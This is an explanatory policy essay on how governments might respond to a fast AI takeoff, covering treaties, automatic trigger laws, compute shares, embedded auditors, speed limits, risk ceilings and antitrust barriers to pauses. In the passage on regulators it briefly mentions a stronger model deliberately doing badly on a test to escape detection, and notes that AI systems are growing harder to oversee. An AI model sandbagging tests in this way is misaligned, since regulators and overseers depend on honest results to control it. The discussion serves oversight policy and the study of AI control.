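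Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol is slower than tightening limits on one it already covers, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022. An AI treaty with the same rules could lower its compute threshold quickly but might take years to cover a new way of making AI more capable.

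The Montreal Protocol also had easier conditions. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI could speed up the development of more capable AI, but CFCs had no similar effect. Waiting six months for a new limit did little harm to an ozone layer that would take decades to recover. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, it falls more than threefold during a six-month wait for a new compute limit.

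MIRI's proposed agreement could adjust faster because it is designed so that few countries would need to consent to a change. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it. The two countries could lower a threshold in days if they agreed, but other countries would have little say.

### Treaties before and during takeoff

A treaty signed before takeoff could prevent it or slow it down. The natural speed of takeoff then matters mainly when a member cheats or leaves, because it determines how much time the others have to react. Suppose a country secretly carried out an entire takeoff under monitoring barely strong enough to deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause. If inspectors had the same chance of discovering it each month, they would catch it before the end 85 per cent of the time if it lasted 60 months, 44 per cent if it lasted 18, and 12 per cent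 if it lasted four. A project that large would be harder to hide than these figures assume, but inspectors would still be more likely to catch a slow takeoff than a fast one.

Governments could negotiate a treaty during a slow takeoff. If Gan's path lasted 60 months, talks as long as SALT I's would have to start by month 20 for a treaty to be in place by the path's halfway point. Governments could also build monitoring devices and correct early mistakes. A treaty signed before takeoff would be better, because it could take effect before many countries and companies had dangerous systems. Either treaty would need procedures for tightening its limits, and a long pause would also need cheap monitoring or a cap on new chips.

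In an 18-month takeoff, talks that took as long as SALT I would have to begin 15 months before takeoff. A treaty already in force could hold if inspectors had permanent access to the main data centres and a small council could change the limits. An agreement negotiated during takeoff would have to be much simpler. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in ten days to ban most nuclear tests, but they had been discussing a test ban for nearly five years. They also left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without on-site inspectors. An emergency AI agreement might similarly cover only what each side can already check, such as whether the largest known data centres are running.

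In a fast takeoff, governments would have almost no chance of negotiating and verifying a new treaty. Two leaders could still agree by telephone to shut down their countries' largest data centres, and each could watch for signs that the other had complied, but neither could quickly rule out a hidden project. A treaty signed years earlier could work if its inspectors had live data and could order an immediate shutdown without a vote. If the treaty relied on periodic inspections, a member that cheated could finish takeoff before the next inspection.

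## Can governments prepare, act faster or slow the takeoff?

Almost every lever that still works in a fast takeoff is one that a government set up beforehand. In its September 2026 paper, GovAI recommends that governments prepare measures for an intelligence explosion in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Governments could also use AI to respond faster, or slow the takeoff until their ordinary procedures can keep up.

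### An automatic trigger

A trigger law names an indicator, a threshold and a duty that starts when the indicator crosses the threshold. Legislators debate and pass the law before takeoff, so nobody has to draft or vote on it during takeoff.

The following example combines proposals from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Suppose auditors inside each leading company regularly test its best model, released or not, and record the model's score on a capability index like Epoch AI's. The indicator is the average rate at which the score rises over three months, and the threshold is twice the rate at the start of takeoff. Once any company crosses the threshold, all of them must devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, which they must publish. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models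 more capable.

If companies publish their safety research, auditors do not need to judge which research is really about safety, because a company that disguised capability research as safety research would be giving it to competitors. Some genuine safety research would still make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that it would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute.

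In Gan's model of takeoff, developers normally spend half their compute on capability research. The duty would cut this to the equivalent of 10 per cent of their compute. Under the square-root assumption, progress would then be about 45 per cent as fast as before. The table applies the duty to Gan's 18-month path, with two possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Alarm sounds | Half of the gain | End of takeoff |
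|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the starting pace | Month 8.5 | Month 21 | Month 25 |
| Four times the starting pace | Month 13.5 | Month 17 | Month 22 |
| Alarm missed | Never | Month 15 | Month 18 |

Missing the alarm permanently loses seven months compared with the lower threshold. A false alarm does less harm. If the auditors need a month to discover that a flawed benchmark triggered it, each company loses about 17 days' progress, while its customers get extra computing power.

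A government should act on an alarm when the chance that it is real exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the loss from acting on a false alarm and M is the loss that acting on a real one would prevent. If M is 20 times F, the threshold is about 5 per cent. A government that followed this rule would act on many false alarms, and after several of them legislators might repeal the law.

A three-month average also reacts slowly, and in a fast takeoff it would be little better than a quarterly report. Auditors could average over shorter periods, but then single unusual test results would set off the alarm more often.

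The law would also have to specify the method of measurement. METR's figure for Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method, so if the law left the method open, a company and a regulator could each choose the one that suited them. Triggers that depend on wording rather than measurement are even harder to define. In 2024, scientists from several countries proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025) point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. For example, a manager might approve a thousand experiments at once without reading any of them.

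The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a discouraging precedent. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. The institute also criticises a proposal for federal testers to evaluate models before release. The testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on how well the testers were staffed.

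The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should start roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether the limits should start now. Governments that wait may change their minds, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones while people argue about whether it has reached this one. All the members favour immediate trials, which could begin by reserving about 5 per cent of compute for published safety research.

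### Can AI make regulators faster?

AI could help regulators respond faster. It could monitor a developer's records continuously, compare a draft rule with existing law, and check thousands of compliance documents in a day. The AI Futures Project adds that AI is well suited to confidential audits, because people can erase its memory afterwards.

It would do less for the parts that depend on consent, litigation or trust. Legislators have to agree, companies need time to answer accusations, and regulators earn trust by getting decisions right over years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to greet another tree.

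The first European AI standard took about 41 months. If AI had made the drafting and the Commission's final review ten times as fast, those steps would have taken just over three months instead of 32. Consultation, revision, voting and adoption would still have taken more than eight months, for a total of just under 12. This estimate is generous, since much of the drafting was negotiation, which AI would speed up less.

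AI also speeds up developers. At eight times the old pace, they would make nearly eight years' progress in those 12 months. The regulator would fall further behind than before, even though it was working three and a half times as fast.

Regulators may also have to use older AI than the companies they oversee. On Gan's 18-month path, a regulator three months behind would end with only about half of the total gain, as would a rival developer with the same lag. Older tools can still add up a company's compute use, but they are much less likely to detect a stronger model deliberately doing badly on a test. GovAI notes that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

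The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Regulators could then often buy a newer model than those used for the research, which would reverse the current gap. Auditors would have to recognise when a model was being used for AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that governments cannot always leave the hardest decisions to better AI later, because some problems will arrive, and some opportunities will disappear, before AI is ready to help.

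### Inspectors and a speed limit

GovAI's paper has an unusually broad group of authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They want governments to see how far companies have automated AI research, to be able to slow it, and to prepare society for the effects.

Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, and how they supervise it. They would also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders need those figures to estimate r, the strength of the software feedback loop. Existing state laws either cover internal research poorly or do not say which indicators to report.

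The paper also suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants, and federal examiners supervise banks in a similar way. Auditors could test a new system before a company used it internally, so officials would not have to wait for a quarterly summary.

To slow progress, the authors suggest safety conditions for continued development, ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and what GovAI's summary calls a "speed limit on capabilities growth". The research group Forethought had discussed a broader speed limit in *Project Ideas* (2024), under which the whole world would keep economic and technological growth below perhaps five times its 2023 rate.

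A speed limit lengthens a fast takeoff more than a slow one. Suppose the limit were twice the pace at which Gan's 18-month path begins. That path would then take about 43 months, and a four-month takeoff with the same shape would take about 40. The faster one would finish slightly sooner only because it would run at the limit from the first day. Both figures assume that inspectors can measure capability accurately and that no developer escapes the limit. Chips would keep accumulating under the limit, so progress could be very rapid if the government later lifted it.

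### What can a regulator promise?

A speed limit controls progress, which is only a rough guide to danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. The regulator limits delays because a longer one might let a rival take the lead.

In Gan's model, the risk at any moment is

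(h + kv) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of running the current model, v is the speed at which capability rises, k is the danger of each step forward, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down does not reduce the total danger from the steps, because AI still takes all of them. It also keeps each model in use for longer. A slowdown therefore helps only if developers use the time to increase S, or if it lets them get through the later, more dangerous stages faster.

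The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Other forecasts are much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The risk ceiling is about 4.9 per cent a month for three leading companies together. Without any safety research, the last model would be 57 times too dangerous, so its risk would have to halve almost six times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, which is within the 30-month deadline. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

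Gan's main solution is to stop capability research for a year and put all compute into safety. After that year the developer has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed, and at that level it cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is fully as productive as assumed, another version of the plan reduces this loss to 4.1 per cent.

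Gan also compares simpler rules, each set to use up to a year of delay.

| Rule | If safety research achieves nothing | Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | Risk rises 5 points | Risk falls 15 to 71 points |
| One-year pause, with the freed compute going to safety | Risk falls 5 points if the pause comes at the start | Risk falls 21 to 68 points |
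| Older models only for AI research | Risk rises 17 points | From a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |
| Monthly risk ceiling | AI cannot finish takeoff without breaking the ceiling | From a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |

The pause helps even when safety research is useless, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer then spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. This result depends on Gan's assumption that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. If catching up quickly is especially dangerous, an early pause could increase the risk.

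Compute shares and pauses have predictable dates, but their effects on risk are uncertain. A ceiling limits the risk in each month but makes the dates uncertain. The risk still accumulates over time, so 30 months at the ceiling would allow a total risk of 77 per cent. A ceiling also requires someone to estimate the risk, whereas auditors can count compute.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late in takeoff, when AI is more dangerous and can do more useful safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause does the most good at the beginning, cutting the risk to 15 per cent. The best start moves to month 9 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of earlier safety knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting only lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 27. The best time to slow down depends mainly on whether lessons from today's models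 will apply to much stronger ones, and nobody has measured that.

### Why can't companies agree to slow down?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle to slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do.

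The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. You have a reason to race if the rival races, but if the rival waits, racing adds 40 points to the risk, so you may prefer to wait too. The same reasoning can apply to companies that take the danger seriously, but they need good evidence that the others have stopped.

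American competition law makes it risky to provide that evidence. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that when competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. A company that pauses alone doesn't break this rule, but its rivals overtake it. A formal agreement carries the greatest legal risk, because the commitments, inspections and penalties that make it credible also prove that it exists. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others.

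Safety might not be a valid antitrust defense for developers that agree among themselves to stop. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. Felstead says the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such an automatic trigger would remove much of the antitrust problem as well as save time.

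### The case against acting early

Governments that regulate early may write bad rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that many bills treat AI as a static technology and define it in ways that may not fit future models. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the EU's AI Act may lock institutions into the wrong path, although the paper recommends that governments become more agile and expert, not that they do less. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) recommends avoiding overregulation now and building the capacity to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. A trigger law fits that approach fairly well, because its main burden begins only when the evidence appears.

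The former Trump adviser David Sacks told critics that an AI agency would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Futures Project replies that slower progress at the American frontier would give Chinese companies less to copy. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, which makes a temporary slowdown easier to defend than an indefinite one.

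The power to slow AI can also benefit whoever holds it. GovAI warns that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that strict regulation would suit Anthropic, whose chief executive is asking for it. Compute shares that apply equally to all leading companies leave less room for favouritism. Risk ceilings depend more on assessors' judgement, which is harder to challenge.

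Some strategists would rather make society resilient than restrain AI. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose concentrating on avoiding strategic disaster instead of racing towards advanced AI or restricting progress. Part of their strategy is to develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Resilience is useful even if takeoff forecasts are wrong, and it does not require rivals to cooperate.

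But AI does not speed up all defences equally. GovAI notes that AI might improve cyberattacks and cyberdefence at similar speeds, whereas a virus spreads by itself and people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. A fast takeoff would leave little time for that physical work. Resilience also offers little protection against losing control of AI if the AI can defeat the defences.

Under another RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", the United States would keep as many options open as possible (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). It would invest in AI safety, ways to monitor AI and verify agreements, modernised security institutions, and emergency plans. It could then move towards any of seven broad strategies, including global leadership in AI, joint development with China, a global moratorium, and unrestrained acceleration. The choice would depend on how close the danger is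 and on whether people can coexist with advanced AI, countries can restrain themselves, one country can gain a decisive lead, and governments can suppress dangerous projects.

This is a sensible response to uncertainty, and most of GovAI's recommendations would support it. Clark doesn't list takeoff speed among the uncertainties, but it determines how long the government can wait before choosing a strategy. A slow takeoff would give officials years to learn which strategy suits the circumstances. In a fast one, a moratorium could stop being possible within months, so officials would have to decide beforehand what evidence would lead them to impose it.
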